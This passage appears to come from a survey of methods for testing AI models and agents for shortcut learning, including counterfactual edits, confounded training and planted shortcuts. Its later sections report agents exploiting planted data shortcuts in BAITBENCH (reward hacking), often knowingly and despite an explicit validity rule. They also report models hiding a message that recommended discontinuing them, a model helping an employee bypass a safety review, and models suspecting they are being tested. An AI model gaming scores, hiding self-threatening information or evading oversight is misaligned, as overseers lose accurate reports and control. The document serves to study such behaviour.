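Suppose instead that an agent mixes rules. Without the word, it refunds 70% of recent requests and 5% of late ones. Adding the word raises these rates to 95% and 30%. The date changes the refund rate by 65 percentage points, so the agent clearly uses it. But the cue effect is 25 points, so when late requests include the word, the agent refunds an additional quarter of them, even though those customers aren't entitled to refunds.

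### Contrast sets

Researchers used both kinds of edit on language models long before they tested agents. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on edits that change the right answer. A contrast set is a small group of test items made by editing one original item, usually to change the answer. For example, the sentence "two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs are face to face" is true of one photograph but becomes false when "chow dogs" is changed to "cats".

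A small edit that changes the right answer leaves most of the original's surface cues in place. If a cue used to accompany the right answer, it now points to a wrong one, which makes the edited item a conflict case. Gardner and colleagues contrast these edits with adversarial examples, which change the input so that a model's answer changes but the right answer does not.

They made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The last column of the table shows how often the model got every item in a set right, including the original.

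| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about numbers and events in a passage (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Whether a sentence is true of two images (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Whether a film review is favorable (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether an opinion supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Which word a phrase belongs to (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

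The scores are percentages, except that DROP's first two columns use a measure with partial credit. The last row shows why it helps to score whole sets. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "they demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "they demanded talks with great urgency". If the model's errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right only 17.3% of the time, which suggests that it often chose the same word in both versions, whatever the phrase contained.

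Models could also score lower because the edited items are harder. To check this, the researchers answered items that their colleagues had edited from four of the datasets. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. The edits therefore made some items harder, but not enough to explain most of the models' losses.

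Most edits took one to three minutes each, but the sentence-parsing edits took about 15 minutes. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's developers write the edits themselves, without checking each one against a model, because such checks would tailor the set to that model's weaknesses.

### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used similar edits mainly to improve training. They paid online workers to rewrite favorable film reviews as unfavorable ones and vice versa, keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Other workers edited one sentence of an SNLI pair, leaving the other fixed, to change the correct answer to each of the two alternatives. Collecting the data cost $10,778.

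A small neural network trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 79.3% on new original reviews and 55.7% on edited ones. The score of BERT, a larger model pretrained on a large amount of text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. On sentence pairs, however, BERT's score fell from 72.2% to 39.7% when workers had edited the first sentence.

These edits also expose classifiers that read only the second sentence. One such classifier got 69.0% of SNLI pairs right, but only 15.4% of pairs with an edited first sentence, which is far below chance. Because it never sees the part that changed, it gives the same answer to an original pair and its two edited versions. The three versions have different labels, so that answer is right for exactly one of them. The classifier is therefore right on one of the two edited versions only when it got the original wrong, which happens 31% of the time, so its expected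 score on the edited pairs is half of that, or 15.5%.

An edit often changes more than its author intends. BERT distinguished original reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the editing had left traces. Kaushik and colleagues limited this problem by editing in both directions, so that the edited reviews included both favorable and unfavorable ones. For the refund agent, a tester could likewise create half of the pairs by taking a late request and making it recent.

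### Why training on edited examples is unreliable

In theory, edited examples should teach a model to ignore spurious cues. Suppose the word "horror" is more common in unfavorable reviews. A worker who edits a horror review to make it favorable leaves the word in, so each pair contains it once with each label. Across all such pairs, "horror" no longer predicts the label.

Training on counterfactual pairs has had mixed results. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews when its training data included the edited reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original film reviews. But Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found no such benefit for sentence pairs, and the extra data made models less robust on some difficult examples.

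Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why this can happen. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let a feature $x$ have an average value of $\mu y$. If an edit reverses the label but leaves $x$ alone, the average of $yx$ over the originals and their edited copies is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu) = 0.$$

The feature $x$ no longer predicts the label on its own. The developer wants this if $x$ is a cue, but it also happens if $x$ is a task-relevant feature that the editors didn't change. For example, editors might turn "the two children are eating" into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". A model trained on many such edits learns to rely on the verb. Because "two" appears with both labels, the model may miss the contradiction when "three" replaces it.

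Joshi and He found this pattern in practice. A model trained on pairs with inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 74.9% on the insertions and 69.3% on the negation edits. But on a set of yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every type of edit they tested.

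Despite this problem, the edits are still useful for testing, because a test doesn't have to teach the model anything. If the right answer to an edited item is clear, a wrong answer is a mistake whether or not the set covers other features. Limited variety matters only when a model passes, since an agent that handles every change of delivery date may still ignore the price or the condition of the goods. Gardner and colleagues likewise write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power".

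Training on the same type of edit that the test uses would also make the test less informative. If a tester tried only insertions, the model trained on insertions would look better than the ordinary one. A developer who trains on edited pairs should therefore reserve some types of edit for testing.

### When an edit goes wrong

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) applied task-relevant edits to the records of 224 cancer patients. Six language models recommended treatments before and after each edit. Turk wrote down in advance how the recommendation should change. For instance, if a tumor changed from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, a model should have dropped the drugs that target HER2. Another language model scored each response 1 for the right change, 0.5 for partly recognizing it and 0 for no change.

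GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 0.575 for agreement with specialists on the original records, but only 0.309 and 0.394, respectively, for changing their recommendations correctly. A model can get a moderate agreement score by proposing the usual treatment for each type of cancer, just as an agent that always gives refunds is right about every recent order.

Models scored lowest on edits to the patient's surgical history, where none scored above 0.172. Turk repeated part of this test with agents that had to retrieve sections of the record through a tool, so they saw the edit in the tool's output. Five of the six models improved, by 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050, although it looked up much the same information as the others.

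But many of the surgery edits were faulty. Three medical professionals reviewed 100 edited cases and judged 37 medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 with edits to surgery. The search-and-replace program that made the edits could delete an operation from one part of a record while other parts still implied it. A model that detected the contradiction and sensibly kept its recommendation would score zero. Turk reports that scores stayed low when only coherent cases were counted, but the reviewed sample had only 20 coherent surgery cases. A second person should therefore read the full edited case, including anything the agent could look up, before it is given to the agent.

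If a model keeps its old recommendation when an edit about surgery should change it, that failure doesn't identify a shortcut. The model might be following a cue, always giving the standard answer, or unaware of how surgery affects treatment. The tester would need to edit the cue as well to distinguish these explanations.

### Finding cues that nobody suspected

Building a counterfactual pair starts with a suspected cue, so it can miss shortcuts the tester hasn't thought of. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CHIVE, an automated search for unsuspected causes of a model's behavior. One language model looks for surprising behavior in another and tests possible explanations by editing the prompt.

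CHIVE first collects 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. The investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out an unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it. It then tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new responses for each. A separate model answers the same question about every response, and a judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation of the behavior.

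In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, treating the input named `max` as the upper limit. When the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in one of 30. Renaming the inputs doesn't change what the program does, so this is a cue edit, and it lowered the error rate by 83 percentage points.

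From each investigation, the researchers kept up to two edits that changed the behavior by at least 50 points and up to two that changed it by no more than 15. They then had an agent redo each edit from a short description, which reproduced the result about 90% of the time. This check is useful because an effect that depends on an edit's exact wording may have little to do with the feature the tester meant to change. They also removed about another tenth of the edits because a judge found that these had changed more than one thing.

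The researchers used these experiments to test other ways of explaining behavior. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from a transcript whether an edit would change the behavior. None of the three tools they gave it for interpreting the target model's activations improved its predictions. Training a model to predict the effects of edits on its own behavior did help, but a different model trained on the same data predicted them just as well. So researchers can use a trained model's account of its own behavior to form hypotheses, but they still need to test them by editing the prompt.

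A feature can have a large effect without being a spurious cue. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review because its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Without that line, it always refused. Models should normally respond to instructions, and the fault was in how the model interpreted this one. CHIVE can find which features influence a model, but someone still has to judge whether they should.

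CHIVE would miss a shortcut that rarely shows, because it investigates only behavior that appears in at least 30% of responses. It also covers little agent behavior, since only about 9% of its main set of prompts came from agent-style conversations and it tests a single response to each prompt rather than a full run.

### Where to make the edit in an agent's run

A chatbot's prompt is usually in one place, but an agent takes in information from several. For the refund agent, a tester could make these edits:

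| Place | Edit to a cue | Edit to a task-relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | Add "urgent" | Ask for a repair instead of a refund |
| Tool description | Call the refund tool "world-class" | State that the tool can't refund gift cards |
| Memory | Change the customer's name in a past case | Change the stored refund period from 30 to 60 days |
| Observation | Reorder the fields in the order record | Change the delivery date |

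*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) edits observations to study why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. In its simulated office, the same call can be followed by a report of failure, a report of success or no report. Keeping the call fixed separates the effect of the report from the effect of having made the call.

A tester can also change the apparent source of a claim. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The model's rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. The model was using the source as a cue, even though a claim's source doesn't determine whether it is true. It can still be reasonable to trust some sources more than others.

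Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe a placebo edit, which replaces part of the history with neutral text of the same length. This helps when an edit adds a lot of text, since a longer history might affect the agent whatever it contains.

### One decision or the whole run

Both versions of a task start from the same situation, but they may not stay comparable once the agent acts. If the versions differ only in the word "urgent", and the agent refunds one customer but refuses the other, the first may thank it and the second may argue. Any later difference in the agent's behavior could come from the word or from the different conversation.

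Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, measured how quickly two runs of a web agent diverge on live websites after an edit. They removed the agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran it again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and edited runs only 28.1% of the time, and the pages it had reached had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. These figures don't apply to every edit, because this one forced a different action at the first step, but they show how far two runs can diverge after a single different action.

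To avoid this problem, a tester can replay a fixed history. The agent receives the same record of earlier actions and observations in both versions, apart from the edit, and the tester samples only its next action. This takes little compute and isolates the edit's influence on that action, but it can miss an influence on an earlier one. Suppose "urgent" makes the refund agent skip looking up the order record. If the fixed history already includes the record, the agent may use the date correctly and show no effect from the cue. The tester should also replay from the point where the agent decides whether to look up the record.

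Running the whole task captures the combined effect. An early mistake might lead to others, or the agent might notice and correct it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) separates a step's direct effect from its effect through later decisions. To measure a step's effect, it recommends having the agent choose that step again rather than deleting the step, because deletion puts the agent in a situation it wouldn't normally encounter.

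Comparing whole runs matters even when the edit is small. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of the ten documents that a search agent sees at one step, then lets the agent continue. It finds that how useful a document is on its own doesn't predict how much removing it affects the rest of the search. For example, a document without the answer might supply a name that the agent needs for its next query.

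The paper attributes everything the agent does differently to the missing document. This is correct only if the agent would otherwise have repeated its original run exactly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that when an agent continues from a changed step, it also makes all its later random choices again. The tester therefore needs to know how often the outcome would change if the agent were rerun from that step without an edit.

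*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests whether replacing one action would have prevented a failure. It continues the run five times with the new action and five times with the original one, then subtracts the original action's success rate from the new one's. If four runs succeed with the new action and three with the original, the estimated gain is only 20 percentage points, although the new action would look like a good repair if judged by its own success rate alone.

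To continue from the middle of a run, the tester has to restore the environment as well as the text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. They continued each with a fixed script instead of a language model, so any differences had to come from the environment. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate.

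The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that position, every restored run matched the original. They would have missed the problem if they had looked only at final results, which were the same in every case, or had compared restored copies only with each other. A tester should therefore restore some runs without any edit and compare them with the original.

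Editing the history but not the environment can also create an impossible situation. If the tester deletes a refund from the agent's record but leaves it in the shop's database, the agent may try to refund the customer again and get a confusing error. To measure the effect of the refund itself, the tester would have to restart from before the refund or delete it from both the record and the database.

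### Clean and noisy interfaces

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is a test that compares whole runs on clean and disrupted versions of the same task. It has 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with 42 types of disruption, such as pop-ups, delays, incoming calls and fake search bars. Seven agents had three attempts at each compatible task in both versions, with up to ten steps per attempt.

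Every agent solved fewer tasks with the disruptions, counting a task as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded. The relative drop ranged from 13.8% to 78.6%. Two phone agents each solved 14 of the 35 clean phone tasks (40.0%), but with the disruptions one solved nine (25.7%) and the other solved three (8.6%).

Scoring an agent on the best of three attempts can make it look more robust than it is. If an agent succeeds in 90% of clean runs and 60% of disrupted ones, and its attempts are independent, its best-of-three scores are 99.9% and 93.6%. The measured drop is then about 6 percentage points instead of 30.

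The disruptions also made agents less safe. The weaker phone agent avoided unsafe actions in every clean run but in only 54.3% of the disrupted ones.

Most of these pairs test general robustness, so an agent can fail them without relying on a shortcut. If a pop-up covers the button the agent needs, the agent should close it, so its behavior should differ from its behavior on the clean page. People completed a sample of the disrupted tasks within ten steps, so those tasks were still possible, though they may have been harder. The fake search bar is closer to a cue edit, because it looks like the right place to type but isn't.

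Wu and colleagues also counted how many steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn an agent's clean run into its disrupted one. Even when both runs succeeded, the number of changes averaged 81% of the clean run's length. Some of this difference may be chance, since an agent can take different routes through the same page even without a disruption. Comparing pairs of clean runs in the same way would show how much the disruptions added.

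## Building confounded tests and planting shortcuts

A counterfactual pair shows whether a cue affects an agent, but not where the agent learned to use it. To find out, testers can create a correlation on purpose and check whether the agent learns it. They can also vary many features of an environment at once, or put a shortcut into a task and count how many agents take it.

### Training on a confounded set

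Suppose a tester trains the shop's refund agent on 1,000 requests. The word "urgent" appears in the recent requests, which deserve a refund, but not in the late ones. The tester then gives the agent conflict cases, meaning recent requests without the word and late requests with it. The feature-strength grid and the always-A experiment both used this design.

The tester has to decide how strong to make the correlation. If "urgent" matches the right action in all 1,000 training requests, the word and the delivery date fit the training data equally well, and the conflict cases show which one the agent follows. If the word matches in only 950, the date fits better, and an agent that still follows the word has learned the less accurate rule.

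Testing several correlation strengths shows how weak the correlation can be before the cue effect disappears. Each strength needs several training runs. Lowering the strength also adds conflict cases. In a training set of 1,000 examples, there are 50 at 95% and 200 at 80%. A tester who wants to separate the effect of correlation strength from the effect of the number of conflict cases can keep the percentage the same and enlarge the dataset.

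The word may also have had an effect before training, since a model could already associate "urgent" with granting requests. Reversing the pairing helps here. The tester trains a second agent on data where "urgent" appears in the late requests instead. If the word's earlier meaning adds $m$ percentage points to the refund rate and the learned association adds or subtracts $l$, the two cue effects are

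$$E_{\text{main}} = m + l, \qquad E_{\text{reversed}} = m - l,$$

so that $l = (E_{\text{main}} - E_{\text{reversed}})/2$. If the word raises refunds by 35 points in the first agent and lowers them by 15 in the second, the learned association accounts for 25 points and the earlier meaning for 10.

This calculation assumes that the two influences add up. They may not, since the search tags in the tool-use experiment had a large effect only when their meaning suited the task. One check is to train a control agent on the same requests without the word "urgent". Its cue effect should be about 10 points in this example. However, the word would be new to this agent during the test, and the novelty might affect its behavior. Another control could be trained with "urgent" on half the recent requests and half the late ones, so that the word is familiar but carries no information.

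Testers who can't train a model can put the confounded examples in its prompt. The prompt should also state the shop's 30-day rule. Otherwise, the agent has to infer what the shop wants from the examples alone, and it might reasonably conclude that it should refund every urgent request.

### HANS and its three heuristics

HANS, the set of sentence pairs mentioned earlier, is a good model for a conflict-case test. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it to test language models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. They suspected that the models relied on three heuristics. Each one treats the second sentence as true if it has a certain kind of overlap with the first:

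- **Lexical overlap:** all its words appear in the first sentence.
- **Subsequence:** it is an unbroken run of words from the first sentence.
- **Constituent:** it is a complete grammatical unit of the first sentence, such as a clause.

The table gives a case where each heuristic fails, along with the number of MNLI training pairs that support and contradict it.

| Heuristic | First sentence | Second sentence | Support | Contradict |
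|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The heuristics are therefore right on 89% to 95% of the training pairs to which they apply. A model may not learn much even from the exceptions. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict lexical overlap, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut, based on negation.

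For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates that support it and five that contradict it. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, so a model couldn't reject a pair just because it described something absurd. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction, so a model was less likely to fail because of an unfamiliar verb.

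BERT and three older models did well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it didn't. HANS accepts either "neutral" or "contradiction" for pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow, so random guessing among MNLI's three labels would get two thirds of them right, and scores near zero indicate that the models were following a systematic rule.

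BERT's scores also depended on the type of sentence. It got 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object. It got 49% right on pairs where a clause introduced by "if" or a similar word need not be true.

McCoy and colleagues attribute much of these failures to the training data. Earlier research had found that BERT could handle grammar that requires telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information to recognize when the two were swapped. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data also reduced the failures. But the design of the model mattered too, since a model that received each sentence's grammatical structure as input did better than two others on some of the conflict cases.

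### Later models on HANS

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues gave HANS sentence pairs to chatbots that had no special training on MNLI. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, then on conflict cases, where it doesn't.

| Model and prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
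| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 94.0% / 100.0% | 98.0% / 61.3% | 96.0% / 94.0% |
| Gemini Pro, direct answer | 81.3% / 97.7% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 77.9% / 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct answer | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three examples | 93.3% / 38.7% | 91.3% / 23.3% | 96.7% / 9.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 100.0% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 3.1% | 99.6% / 1.6% |

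GPT-4 did far better than BERT but still lost many points on two of the heuristics. Reasoning step by step raised its accuracy by 14 points on the constituent conflict cases but lowered it by about 12 on the subsequence conflict cases.

The conflict cases alone can be misleading. When GPT-3.5 Turbo saw three example pairs from MNLI first, its accuracy on the constituent conflict cases fell from 40.2% to 9.3%, which looks like a sharp increase in shortcut use. To check, compare how often the model says that the second sentence follows when it does and when it doesn't. With accuracies $A_{\text{follows}}$ and $A_{\text{conflict}}$, the difference is

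$$D = A_{\text{follows}} - (1 - A_{\text{conflict}}) = A_{\text{follows}} + A_{\text{conflict}} - 1.$$

The difference was 7.7 points without the examples and 6.0 with them, so the model could hardly tell the two kinds of pair apart in either condition. The examples mainly made it say "follows" more often. On lexical overlap, however, the difference fell from 53.3 points to 32.0, so the examples made the model worse at distinguishing the pairs.

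Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, whether they answer directly or see examples first. Their HANS results for Llama 2 support this only when the models saw examples. With direct answers, the 70-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 7-billion one on all three sets of conflict cases, and the 13-billion version did much worse than both on two of them.

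All these models are now old. HANS has been public since 2019, so a current model could score well because its training data included HANS or similar sentences. Anyone using the design today should write new templates and choose heuristics relevant to an agent's work.

### Varying twelve factors at once

A conflict-case test usually examines one suspected cue, but many features of an agent's environment could influence what it does. Testing them one at a time would show their effects in only one setting. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 factors independently and estimated the effect of each statistically.

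The 11 environments gave models a chance at unsanctioned behavior, meaning actions the people in charge would disapprove of. In one, an email assistant could fail to send a message opposing a purchase of computer chips. In another, an assistant that sorted a chief executive's messages could hide one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. A separate language model judged each run against a written description of the behavior.

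Six of the twelve factors were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model that acts to achieve a goal.

| Strategic factors | Other factors |
|---|---|
| A stated goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions |
| A conflict between that goal and what people want | Instructions to act independently or ask people first |
| A threat to replace or restrict the AI | Instructions on how to reason |
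| Human review of its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

The 12 factors have two to eight values each, which gives about 7.4 million combinations in an environment that has all of them. The researchers could not test every combination, so they drew each factor's value at random, independently of the others. This way, every run provides some evidence about all 12 factors. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and 21% of the runs included unsanctioned behavior.

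They modeled the probability of such behavior as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b - c_1(F_1) - \dots - c_{12}(F_{12})\big)},$$

where $F_i$ is the value of factor $i$, $c_i$ is that factor's estimated contribution, and $b$ is a baseline for the model and environment. The contributions add up on the scale of log-odds. If a change in one factor doubles the odds, a rate of 1% becomes about 2%, while a rate of 50% becomes 67%. This makes it easier to compare an effect in an environment where misbehavior is rare with one in an environment where it is common.

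The largest effects came from four factors: giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with that goal, telling the model to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and telling it either to act independently or to consult people. When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected a model in a given environment, it increased unsanctioned behavior 92% of the time. Whether the action would achieve anything had little effect.

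Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each group of factors improved the statistical model's predictions, both alone and when added to the other group. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the improvement, and for between 30% and 70% in most language models. They found no clear trend in this share as language models became more capable.

The date and the tag name come closest to pure cues like [REF], because neither should change what a model does. Tag names had very small effects, except that "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING" had a small but detectable effect on the most capable models. Safety researchers have often used that name in published tests, so models may have learned to associate it with being tested. Adding irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's, so an average over all the models would partly hide both effects.

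A large effect isn't always evidence of a shortcut or a bad motive. In the chip-purchase environment, the Claude 4.5 models almost never withheld the email unless there was a goal conflict. In the transcripts, they often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which may be a sensible response to a serious disagreement. Testers therefore still have to read some of the runs behind an estimate.

The equation also can't represent a factor that raises the rate in some situations and lowers it in others. The researchers repeated some combinations to see how predictable the behavior was. Even an extended version of the equation with more factors explained, on average, only about half of the predictable variation.

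### Tuning an environment until something happens

In the first versions of these environments, the models typically never misbehaved, so the researchers had to revise them. Revising a scenario until the model misbehaves can create a false effect. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the agent faces replacement, and the true rate of misbehavior is 5% in all of them. With 20 runs per version, there is a 79% chance that at least one version shows misbehavior in three or more runs, a rate of at least 15%. If the tester keeps that version, removes the threat and sees the rate return to 5%, the threat will seem to have at least tripled the rate.

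New runs with the threat would correct for this luck, but not for wording that the tester had adjusted until the scenario worked with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tried their revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They still gave more weight to conditions they expected to cause misbehavior, such as a goal conflict (present in 75% of runs), so they may have underestimated the rates in the other conditions. Some models also wrote that they were probably being tested, and might act differently in ordinary use.

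### Three shortcuts in tables of data

Testers can also put a shortcut into the task itself. In *BAITBENCH*, an agent writes a program that predicts a target from a table with 50 numeric features. It can submit as many versions as it likes within a time limit, and each gets a score on a public test set. A hidden test set doesn't contain the shortcut, so a program that relies on the shortcut should do well on the public test and poorly on the hidden one.

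The first family of tasks uses what the researchers call entity overlap. Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and has the target

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $\beta$ is a fixed list of coefficients, and $b_e$ is an offset shared by all rows from entity $e$. The features account for about 40% of the variation in the target, the offset for 40% and noise for 20%. Each training entity has four rows in the training data and one in the public test, while the hidden test contains only new entities.

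A program with the exact value of $\beta$ but no estimates of the offsets would have a typical error of $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ standard deviations on both tests. Averaging an entity's four training targets captures the offset and reduces the public error to about $\sqrt{0.2 + 0.2/4} = 0.50$. The hidden test has no earlier targets to average, and a program that used the overall mean instead would have an error of about 1.

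In the near-duplicate family, rows have no identifiers, but each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target:

$$y = \beta'^\top u + \zeta.$$

The copies share the underlying features $u$ and a random offset $\zeta$, which has a standard deviation of 0.8. A program that doesn't exploit the copies can't reduce its error below 0.8, whereas one that takes the target from the closest training row has an error of zero. The hidden test has no such copies.

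In the no-signal family, every label is an independent coin flip, so there is nothing to learn. An honest agent should report that it can't beat 50%. But the smallest public test has only 20 rows, so an agent that tried 50 unrelated rules would have a 65% chance of finding one that scored at least 75%. With 20,000 rows, scoring that high by chance is practically impossible.

### How often agents used the shortcuts

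The researchers tested seven agents on tables with 100, 10,000 and 100,000 rows. They asked for the best score in every run, and in half the runs they added a validity rule that told the agent not to keep a result that depended on leaked data, duplicates, entity overlap or a similar shortcut. Each agent completed 180 runs, with ten tasks per combination of conditions. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged whether each submitted program exploited a shortcut, and the table shows the average of their verdicts.

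| Agent | All runs | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Overall | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

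The validity rule lowered the overall rate by only about 6 points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it didn't help either. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half its runs. In the runs where it recorded some, its rate was 46.8%.

Agents exploited entity overlap in 82.5% of runs and near-duplicates in 72.5%, but the judges found an exploit in only 16.3% of no-signal runs. Exploit rates fell as the tables grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. The researchers think this is because larger tables make the honest signal easier to learn. In the smallest entity-overlap task, the training data contain only 20 entities, and the rows for each are nearly identical, so there is too little data to estimate 50 coefficients well. Agents could in principle solve this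 task without the shortcut, but they had little other information to use.

It's also debatable whether every exploit was cheating when the instructions lacked the validity rule. They forbade using the public test's targets except through the scoring program, but averaging an entity's *training* targets doesn't break that rule. Data scientists do something similar when they expect future data to include the same customers. The example log in the instructions even included a group average, although it marked that attempt as discarded. The 54.0% rate with the validity rule is stronger evidence of misconduct, because that rule explicitly named entity overlap and duplication.

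The judges saw each program's score on the hidden test before giving a verdict, and their instructions told them to count a program as reward hacking if it showed the expected gap between the two scores. So the gap can't independently confirm their verdicts, even though its median for prediction error was 1.005 in the runs they flagged and 0.012 in the others. The judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, though less often on the no-signal tasks. In 25 mostly difficult cases where a person also reached a clear verdict, each judge agreed with the person 19 times.

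*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that, for programming tasks, a language-model judge worked well in unambiguous cases and hidden tests added little. This may not hold for tabular data, where a program that exploits duplicates can look like an ordinary prediction method. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect.

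### Following a cue or knowingly taking a shortcut

An agent that searches whenever it sees [REF] may not know that the tag influences it. Likewise, an agent in BAITBENCH might choose a nearest-neighbor method, which predicts from the most similar training rows, because it scored well, and not notice the duplicates. Or it might find the duplicates, realize that they make the score misleading, and use them anyway. These agents could all produce the same scores, so the researchers examined what the agents wrote.

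Both judges found an exploit in 681 runs. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the agents' written comments in these runs as follows:

| What the agent wrote | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
| Mentioned only a general concern, such as overfitting | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 6.8% |
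| Wrote nothing usable | 0.9% |

The agent named the shortcut or questioned the method in 59.3% of the runs. The researchers report that 92.4% showed some awareness, but that figure includes general remarks about overfitting, which an agent could make without knowing about the duplicates. Naming a shortcut also doesn't show that the agent considered it wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its runs.

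The validity rule changed the agents' descriptions more than their programs. Of 552 matched pairs of runs, 282 exploited the shortcut both with and without the rule. In the pairs with comments to compare, the share of agents that questioned the method rose from 9.7% without the rule to 26.5% with it. The agents that questioned it under the rule had been told that such a method didn't count, but they submitted the program anyway.

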